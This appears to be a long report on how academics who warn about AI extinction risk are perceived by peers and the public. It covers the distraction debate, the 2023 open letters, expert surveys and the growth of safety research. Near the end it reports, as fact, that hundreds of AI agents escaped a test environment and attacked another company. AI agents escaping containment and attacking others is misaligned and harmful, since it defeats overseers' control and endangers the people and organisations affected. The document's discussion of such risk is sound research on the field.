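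A warning about AI could resemble either Wilson's posts or the partisan ones. Someone who says that the risk deserves attention is making a general appeal like most of Wilson's. Krueger calls for a specific policy, stopping the most advanced development, and the nuclear result suggests that the effect on his credibility would depend on how people feel about that policy. If one party took up the cause, the same words might start to sound partisan. People who warn about AI also tend to talk about their own fears, and *Narratives of hope and concern?* notes that researchers know little about how doing this affects a climate scientist's credibility.

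### Credibility among peers

*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes two kinds of credibility. A scientist who campaigns may lose the public's trust, or may make other scientists doubt that she can still produce objective knowledge. Her peers' doubts matter more to her career, because only they can properly judge whether her work is objective. Kotcher's participants could forgive Wilson for wanting to cut emissions from coal plants, but members of the public don't write tenure letters or have a say over grants.

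Kotcher, who spent four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, told Eos that there was "a lot of normative pressure" in science against anything resembling advocacy. Scientists often justify this pressure by pointing to how the public might react. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) argues that scientists should generally avoid political involvement because it costs science public trust. A colleague who believes this has a reason to disapprove of an advocate even if he agrees with her, because she is risking trust that all scientists depend on. Kotcher and colleagues found no noticeable drop in the credibility of scientists in general after Wilson's posts. If that is typical, advocates are being harmed by disapproval that rests partly on a mistake.

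The scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed thought it acceptable to post political opinions on topics within one's own field but inappropriate to post them on other topics, and they believed their peers agreed. They even expected speaking within one's field to bring a small net benefit to reputation. By this standard, it should be acceptable for a machine learning professor to warn about machine learning.

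Colleagues can disagree about where an AI researcher's expertise ends. She may know a great deal about how neural networks fail, but a prediction of extinction also depends on how companies, armies and governments would respond to those failures. Colleagues can therefore treat her warning as expert testimony or amateur politics, depending on whether they like it. A philosopher such as Bostrom is more open to challenge on the technical half of the argument.

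### The charge of distraction

Calling a researcher an alarmist implies that she is wrong. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms accuse her of something worse, which is doing damage even if she is sincere. They argue that the time journalists and officials spend on a hypothetical superintelligence is taken from people whom a faulty algorithm has refused a loan or parole.

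Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were already raising this worry before ChatGPT, and it spread after the open letters of 2023. The editors of *Nature* compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said talk of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers, but that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

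The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors made a fuller case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she objects partly to who is speaking. Technology leaders are overwhelmingly white men without disabilities, who seldom need to worry that a biased algorithm will turn them down for a job. They also profit from AI, and she thinks they know that fear of a distant calamity can distract from AI's present harms.

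Jecker's point about money is a good reason to be suspicious of a chief executive, but not of a professor who owns no shares and wants the companies to stop. If she gives the same warning as the executives, colleagues may still suspect her of having the same motives.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds that each one needs evidence. One claim is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from current harms. Investment did rise while people were talking about extinction, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected bias or privacy as a result, since companies have their own reasons to care about harms that embarrass them today.

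### Why AI ethics and AI safety quarrel

AI ethics researchers mostly study the harms of existing systems, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. Despite the hostility between them, they and AI safety researchers both want to prevent AI from hurting people, and their work overlaps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant the same thing until he discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

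Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks the two fields are at odds mainly because they compete for attention and resources. He is a mathematician who sides with AI safety, a term he uses mainly for work on existential risk, which is narrower than most researchers' usage. He had expected each side to accuse the other of taking attention away from it, but he found that the demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about the ethicists' actual work.

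This may be because safety researchers were getting the headlines in 2023, rather than because they are more generous. People who already have the public's attention rarely need to ask others to stop talking. Some safety researchers also rank the problems in a way that ethicists could find insulting. Geoffrey Hinton said that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he added that those were happening now and needed urgent action. Häggström complains that the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres quoted the comparison but left out the qualification.

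Gebru and Torres have a deeper objection, tracing people who fear superintelligence and people who want to build it quickly to the same group of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. On this view, safety researchers will join the rush to build superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström once found the idea absurd, but concedes that leaders of top AI companies have endorsed warnings about extinction while racing to build the technology. An academic who shares the fear but has no interest in transhumanism may still be held responsible for the whole group.

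Häggström also speculates that mockery became a habit. Ethicists often open a talk by saying they won't be discussing the Terminator, to show that they are level-headed. He thinks that after enough repetitions, they may come to believe the subject is silly. If he is right, dismissing existential risk has been an easy way to gain respect, as well as an opinion about the evidence.

Whether AI ethics and AI safety compete for attention depends on whether the total is fixed. Suppose that ethics gets 60 units of attention and safety gets 40. If the total stays at 100 and safety rises to 60, ethics must fall to 40. But if warnings about extinction make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, the total might rise to 150, with 80 for safety and 70 for ethics. Ethics would then have more attention than before but a smaller share of it, so its researchers could truthfully complain that safety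 had overshadowed them even though the warnings had helped their field.

Häggström cites two early attempts to find out whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI ethics or add to it. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023 after that spring's warnings. ChatGPT also became famous that year, so the warnings may not have caused the rise. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of dealing with problems in AI ethics.

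### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a much larger test, with 10,800 participants in three online experiments. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

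Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group thought much more likely.

One result did suggest that existential warnings distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some striking results were likely by chance, and after correction this one narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from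 zero. Its margin of error is consistent with a drop of about 0.2 points, but hardly with one of 0.42.

Hoes and Gilardi's method may have made distraction hard to detect. People who have stopped thinking about a problem may still think it important, and asking participants about bias and job losses reminded them of these problems. In the third experiment, everyone rated all the statements, including those about immediate harms. A better test might be to ask people an open question about AI some days later and count the problems they mention.

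The participants were also members of the public who had read a few headlines once, whereas the charge is mostly about how editors choose stories, officials draft laws and funders award grants over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the charge, but notes that they leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes herself said only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

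Competition between AI safety and AI ethics seems most likely over research money. A newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and biased algorithms, but a department with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in alignment and a specialist in fairness. To test whether safety research takes money from ethics, someone would have to track budgets and appointments over several years, and compare universities that received new money for safety with similar ones that didn't. If the new money came on top of existing budgets, ethics might lose nothing. If departments moved posts from ethics to safety, the ethicists would have a real grievance, and the professor who warned about extinction would be one of their colleagues.

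## What the public statements of 2023 changed

Before 2023, a machine learning professor who warned about extinction could point to few eminent colleagues who agreed. Over about ten weeks that spring, two of the three best-known figures in deep learning said publicly that they were worried, and more than a hundred professors of AI signed a statement that mentioned extinction. These statements may have changed what a professor could safely say, but AI systems also improved dramatically around the same time, and people may have been reacting to that instead.

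### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing concerns that included propaganda, the automation of jobs and a loss of control across society. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Bengio, Russell and Musk. According to a news report on techyes, some experts thought the letter overstated the risk, while others agreed about the risk but not the proposed pause. Readers also could not easily tell why someone had signed, since concern about jobs alone was reason enough.

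Hinton left Google a few weeks later to warn about AI. Bengio told TIME that the two of them had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Hinton had also been a company employee, so we can't treat his earlier silence as clear evidence that he feared his colleagues' reaction.

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. Krueger, whom colleagues had mocked for raising the subject as a student, says he initiated it. The March letter had demanded a moratorium, but the new statement was a single sentence, quoted in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), and a professor could sign it without committing to a date, a probability or a policy. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement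 was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, and that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

The organisers were openly trying to change what people felt able to say. They wrote in the preamble that they wanted to "open up discussion", as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic brought the statement publicity, but also suspicion that they were advertising the power of their products. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed when the statement came out. The public was unlikely to be shocked, since 61%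 of Americans already thought that AI threatened humanity's future, according to a poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. If signing took courage, it was mainly because of what other scientists might think.

Dozens of AI experts, along with Hawking and Musk, had already signed an open letter in January 2015. It called for research to keep AI from becoming unsafe or uncontrollable, and also raised the hope of ending disease and poverty. A professor could sign it without believing that AI might kill people. The 2023 statement was much shorter, but signing it revealed more about a person's beliefs.

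### Why Bengio had looked the other way

At the end of May 2023, the BBC's website reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, though he had never said so. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explains that he was troubled by the question of whether that work was dangerous. He had worked on AI since 1986 and had built his identity around doing something useful for science and humanity.

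He had already read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, and he says he understood intellectually how an AI's behaviour could diverge from what people intended. But he hadn't taken in what this meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that nobody could easily design safety mechanisms for machines so unlike existing ones. So he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

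When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him, because it had largely mastered language and could usually appear to reason. GPT-4 was visibly better at this. He suspected that OpenAI had improved it without fundamental changes, by using more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap in reasoning. For these reasons, he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

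Hinton had given him another reason to worry about what would come next. Computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey only about 39 bits of information a second by speaking, so many computers can learn in parallel and pool the results. If Hinton is right, a machine that merely matched the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass us.

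Bengio signed the March letter and began reading more about AI safety. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this hard to accept because it threatened his sense of his own worth. He writes that most of us want to think of ourselves as good, and that human nature leads us to brush such thoughts aside or look for comforting arguments.

Protecting one's self-image is a different obstacle from stigma, and job security would not remove it. A scientist who does this deceives herself as well as others, so she will give a low probability of catastrophe even on an anonymous form. A survey cannot distinguish her from someone who examined the argument and found it weak. The threat to self-image should be greatest for people who have spent their careers making AI more capable, and smaller for philosophers and astronomers. That fits the subject's early history,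 when most of its advocates came from outside computer science, although outsiders also had less technical reason to doubt the danger.

Bengio says very little about fear of his peers. He comes closest when he writes that it is difficult to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others", but there he is embarrassed about changing his mind rather than about the topic. With tenure and a Turing Award, he had less to fear from colleagues than almost anyone, so a younger researcher might have written a very different essay.

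He does believe that others were afraid to speak. In the University Affairs interview *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), he describes a radical shift since the March letter, even among researchers, and says that many had worried about the risks but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". He was well placed to hear such admissions, but his account of them is second-hand. His recollections of his own position also vary. In the same interview he counts himself among the "few nuts" who had urged caution, while in his essay he regrets having ignored, for most of his career, that AI could be used for harm.

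### How a statement can release private opinions

Suppose ten professors privately fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each will say so publicly once a certain number of the others have. Those numbers are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

One professor in the group is willing to speak about existential risk from AI before anyone else does. A second speaks after hearing the first. Everyone else is waiting until at least three people have spoken, so nobody else does. A visitor would conclude that the risk is an odd preoccupation of two people in the group.

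Now suppose that the most cautious of the ten, who was waiting for all nine others, speaks because a new AI system has alarmed her. With the two who were going to speak anyway, that makes three. The two professors who were waiting for three join in, making five. The remaining five, who needed to hear from 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 others, follow one after another until all ten have spoken, though nine of them have the same opinions and caution as before.

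In this example, any of the eight silent professors could have prompted the others to speak. In practice, people pay more attention to a Turing Award winner than to a postdoctoral researcher, so Hinton and Bengio probably had more influence than the example suggests. A joint statement can also work when nobody is brave enough to go first. If an organiser asks all ten privately and promises to publish only if they all sign, each can sign knowing that her name will appear with nine others.

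This can happen without pluralistic ignorance, because the professors might know exactly what their colleagues think and still not want to be the third person to say it. The mechanism could therefore have operated in language research, where the average guess about colleagues' views on AI catastrophe was accurate in 2022. It does require that some people are already worried. When Russell spoke up in 2014, few in deep learning followed, perhaps because too few of them were worried, or because the worried ones needed more people to speak first.

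If the 2023 statements worked mainly in this way, many researchers should already have been worried in private, and their opinions needn't have changed afterwards. If the statements persuaded people instead, private concern should have risen after that spring.

### Private opinion moved earlier

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times, with almost the same questions. The third survey ran in October 2023, about five months after the extinction statement (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The fourth ran in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a comparable group a similar question about AI safety in the autumn of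 2019 and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The table shows the share of respondents who thought society should prioritize safety research more than it did at the time. It also shows when respondents expected the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, to reach 50%.

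| Survey | Respondents | Want more priority for safety research | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 47% | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 | 68% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

Nearly all of the rise in support for safety research came before the statements, and before ChatGPT. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the 69% in early August of that year. It gives 49% for 2016, slightly more than the 47% in the original paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but that difference is small compared with a rise of about 20 points.

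We can't be sure how much of the rise between 2016 and 2022 had happened by 2019, because the definition of safety research changed between surveys. In 2016, AI Impacts defined it as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, and gave research on long-term existential risks as an example. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few engineers would object to those aims, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the new definition may explain their higher figure. The 2022 survey returned to the old wording and still found 69%, so the change in wording doesn't explain the rise by 2022.

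The flat line after 2022 is hard to interpret because the question asks whether safety should have *more* priority than it has now, and safety received a good deal more attention in 2024 than in 2022. Someone who gave the same answer in both years may have wanted a higher level of effort in 2024.

The questions about extinction are more relevant, since wanting more safety research was never an embarrassing opinion. In 2022, 48% of respondents, answering anonymously, gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", while 25% put the chance at zero. Many researchers were therefore privately worried before the statements circulated.

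In October 2023, after months of public warnings, only 38% gave that outcome at least a 10% chance, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median answer to a more direct question, about whether AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, stayed at 5%, and the average barely changed. If the statements had persuaded many researchers, these figures should have gone up.

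By December 2024, the median answer to the direct question had doubled to 10%, but this mostly reflects people's habit of answering in round numbers. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median had only just reached 10%.

After the March letter called for a pause, the share of researchers who favoured slower AI progress didn't grow either. In 2023 about 35% said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years. In December 2024 the share was 34%, and another 34% preferred faster progress. But support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

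All this is consistent with the idea that the statements let people voice opinions they already held, but also with the statements having had no effect on researchers, because the surveys measure what people think and not what they are willing to say. Zhang and colleagues did ask about willingness to speak, but about lethal autonomous weapons. A quarter of their respondents said they would speak out publicly if their organisation decided to work on them. Many AI researchers were evidently prepared, at least in principle, to take a public stand on something.

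Scorn did not disappear in the summer of 2023 either. In October, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The question was about people in general, so the answers don't show what respondents thought of worried colleagues. Still, a young researcher who saw that figure might hesitate to raise the subject with colleagues.

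### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, objecting that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

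These are good reasons to distrust any single percentage. The 2023 survey paper cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. But the surveys framed the question in much the same way each time, so framing can't easily explain why answers changed between 2016 and 2022 or stayed flat afterwards.

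A change in who replied could explain it. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and the 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%. Everyone else's median was the same, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the 5% figure.

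Her reply doesn't rule out turnover. AI conferences grew quickly, and many of the 2022 respondents would have been students or outside the field in 2016. The rise in support for safety research may partly come from newer researchers rather than from professors who changed their minds.

These surveys also reach senior scientists least well. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this in their own survey, where respondents had published less work, or less influential work, than those who didn't respond.

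### What the machines did

Bengio changed his mind because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He doesn't credit a letter or a colleague, and he was already worried when he signed the March letter. He and Hinton, the two most influential converts of 2023, reached their conclusions separately.

The surveys also suggest that the new AI systems impressed researchers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account of the 2023 survey, respondents expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner than respondents had in 2022. They gave an even chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116, compared with 2164 in the earlier survey. Neither of the 2023 statements was a forecast of when such machines would arrive, so the new systems are the more likely cause of the change.

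But the same respondents didn't become more afraid of extinction in 2023. Seeing better machines changed their estimates of when powerful AI would arrive much more than their estimates of how dangerous it would be. Even among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

The two causes probably worked together, since the new AI systems gave researchers a reason to speak and the statements let them do so alongside others. We can't separate their effects using these surveys, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both statements all came out in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. An anonymous survey in January or February 2023 would have helped, as would a question about whether respondents felt able to discuss extinction at work. Bengio's testimony that worried colleagues had kept quiet is some evidence that the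 statements mattered, but the case that the new systems changed leading researchers' minds is stronger.

### From 2023 to 2026

The 2023 statement attracted a wide range of people partly because it proposed no remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that proposed a drastic one, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, three of the field's most eminent scientists, all signed it.

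In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the sample was small and Krueger was one of the three researchers who ran the study. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. The remark about academics risking their funding if they discussed the subject also comes from these interviews, so the statements of 2023 had not made everybody feel safe.

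In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their wording for the press to sound sensible. Within days, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came forward with their own warnings.

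This resembles the example of the ten professors, and here too another event came first. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that summer and attacked another AI company. Some researchers may have been waiting for a colleague to speak, and the attack may have frightened others. Company researchers also have commercial reasons to choose their words carefully, so Coxon's account doesn't show that professors were doing the same.

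Some of the people who spoke up had never hidden their concerns. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had already helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, but his estimate of the danger had since changed.

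A more recent Cybernews poll, from October 2026, surveyed 103 AI researchers, too few for the results to be strong evidence. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while almost 10% expected it to be extremely bad.

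Dissenters have also continued to speak publicly. LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect them to resist being switched off. Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Dietterich's objection, which was milder and perhaps harder to answer, was that most respondents to these surveys probably haven't analysed the risk carefully. He said that anyone who wanted useful answers should fund research to assess each risk and benefit properly.

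## How the field's growth made some of the work respectable

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who compared people worried about existential risk to missionaries, told the same publication that safety research was now a "super, super hot topic". Safety research can become popular without many academics changing their minds about extinction, because the field can grow around problems that have little to do with extinction.

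### What a larger field gives a professor

By one count, the three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted a total of nine papers on AI safety in 2019. If each paper had five authors and nobody wrote two, only 45 people would have published on the subject at these conferences that year. In such a small group, many would have been collaborators, and conferences don't normally let people review their close collaborators' work. A new alignment paper would therefore often have gone to a specialist in something else, who might have known the subject only by its reputation. In 2025 the same conferences accepted 744 safety papers, which on the same assumptions gives about 3,700 potential reviewers.

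The field's growth helps less with tenure letters, because someone who started a doctorate on alignment in 2024 won't be senior enough to write one for at least ten years.

Conference organisers can also change what reviewers look for. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) invited papers for a special track on alignment at its 2025 and 2026 conferences. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association, objected to the "AI-doomer" perspective of the AI Impacts survey. In its call for the 2026 track, AAAI listed the control of superintelligence among the topics and wanted to present alignment problems as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". It asked reviewers to consider whether a paper dealt with a problem central to building safe AI and whether it engaged with earlier alignment research. A reviewer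 who thinks alignment is a waste of time can mark a paper down as unimportant in an ordinary track, but that would be harder to justify under these criteria.

AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track and expanded the programme committee to more than 28,000 people, almost three times the previous year's number. An author with an unusual paper could hardly guess who would review it. The special alignment track offered more predictable reviewers, but AAAI did not let papers move between tracks, so authors had to decide before submitting whether they wanted their work labelled as alignment research.

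Faculty posts are harder to count than papers, since a department may advertise for a machine learning specialist and appoint someone who works on safety. There are some signs of openings. Saphra was about to become a professor at Boston University when Transformer interviewed her, and two of the three chairs of AAAI's alignment track work at MIT. Oxford AIGI, a university centre for AI governance, publishes on machine unlearning, on who should develop which AI evaluations, and on what the United States and China might usefully discuss. These examples don't show how many posts exist or how many good candidates compete for each.

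### How fast the field has grown

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, uses the broadest definition of AI safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and that annual output rose by 312%. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of AI was growing too. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. These citation counts are hard to reconcile with a general stigma against safety work, although a definition this broad includes many popular papers on ordinary engineering.

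According to more recent ETO figures, American organisations produced 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The six most productive organisations were all universities or public academies, with Carnegie Mellon first. American output grew by 66% over the period, less than that of any other country in the top ten, while China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%. Most of the testimony about stigma comes from North America and Britain, so some of the growth happened among people it does not describe.

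The count that gave nine papers for 2019 is narrower. It used a language model to separate safety research from related subjects such as fairness and general reliability, based on the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which hasn't taken place yet.

| Year | Safety's share of the programme | Number of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
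| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. That is about when we would expect papers from researchers who turned to safety after ChatGPT and the public statements, though we can't use the timing to separate their effects. Many new language models also appeared around then, and companies wanted to make them polite and difficult to misuse, which gave people a commercial reason to do the same research.

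The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found slower growth by searching for keywords. It counts papers at six conferences on "responsible AI", a category that covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. Security and safety papers more than doubled, from 276 in 2023 to 641 in 2025, while the language model's count rose sevenfold. The two methods cover different conferences and define safety differently. ETO notes that the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it, so nobody can call either figure wrong.

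At the general conferences in Stanford HAI's data, responsible AI has stayed near 8% of accepted papers since 2019. Within that category, safety grew while transparency and explainability barely moved, going from 393 papers in 2023 to 405 in 2025. Safety's share of all topic labels rose from 25% to 37%, while transparency's fell from 36% to 23%. This could be because researchers began to call their explainability work safety, or because explainability became less fashionable.

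### Students who want the topic

Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs people early in their careers with experienced safety researchers, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. MATS says its first full-scale cohort, in the summer of 2022, had 31 fellows, and that summer's 33% acceptance rate implies about 94 applicants. For the summer of 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applications and 126 offers, a 23-fold increase in applications over four years.

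Much of the growth in applications to MATS came early. Longterm Wiki lists 461 applicants for the summer of 2023, which would mean applications grew about fivefold in the first year and fivefold again over the next three. Applications may have levelled off since. MATS accepted 4.3% of applicants in the summer of 2025, and if it took about 100 people, around 2,300 had applied, slightly more than in 2026. But MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so some people may be waiting for a later one.

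MATS can attract applicants who aren't worried about extinction. It offers fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where many applicants would like to work. Some people in the field complain that half the fellows finish the programme unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. A defender of MATS disputes this, but agrees that mentors increasingly want people who can run experiments. A participant in two cohorts thought most fellows were very concerned, though he had met some who seemed never to have considered the question.

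The students' motives may not matter much to a professor. In 2014, a considerate adviser had reason to steer students away from alignment to protect their careers, but an adviser who refuses the topic now may lose good applicants to one who accepts it. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some language researchers to embrace mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers. They also pointed out that funders need grant recipients.

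### Governments as readers

Bengio went on the radio about a decade ago to play down fears of superintelligence. He now chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which assesses the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. The senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon.

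Contributing to an official assessment of AI is a form of service that universities already understand, since climate scientists do similar work for the IPCC. The assessment also gives academics' research a visible use. An assistant professor whose method for testing AI for dangerous abilities appears in it can tell a tenure committee who needed the result, which can impress even members who have no opinion about extinction.

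Governments have also helped set the research agenda. Singapore organised a second international meeting on safety research in May 2026, a year after the first. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the aim was to encourage public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities. The participants updated their priorities to account for autonomous agents and growing misuse. A professor who might once have had to cite Bostrom in a grant application can now cite a list of problems that an international group of scientists considers urgent.

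This official standing applies to AI safety in the broad sense. Bengio and his colleagues discuss loss of control alongside misuse and malfunction. A government can want all three studied without thinking that extinction is likely, and the work is respectable partly because it leaves that question open.

### What exactly became respectable

Most of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count are about the behaviour and inner workings of existing models. Four subjects make up 73% of the total: interpretability (657 papers), training models to behave as intended (457), robustness to deliberate attack (298), and red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving (286). Another 55 papers are about evaluating dangerous abilities, a newer subject. Eight are about strategy and forecasting, where an argument about the probability of extinction would most naturally belong.

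This large difference in numbers isn't direct evidence that the papers are treated differently. Machine learning conferences mainly publish experiments, algorithms and proofs. A paper arguing for a halt to AI development would look out of place there even if every reviewer agreed with it, and most people who write such arguments probably send them elsewhere. We would need to know how many such papers reviewers see before blaming them for the shortage.

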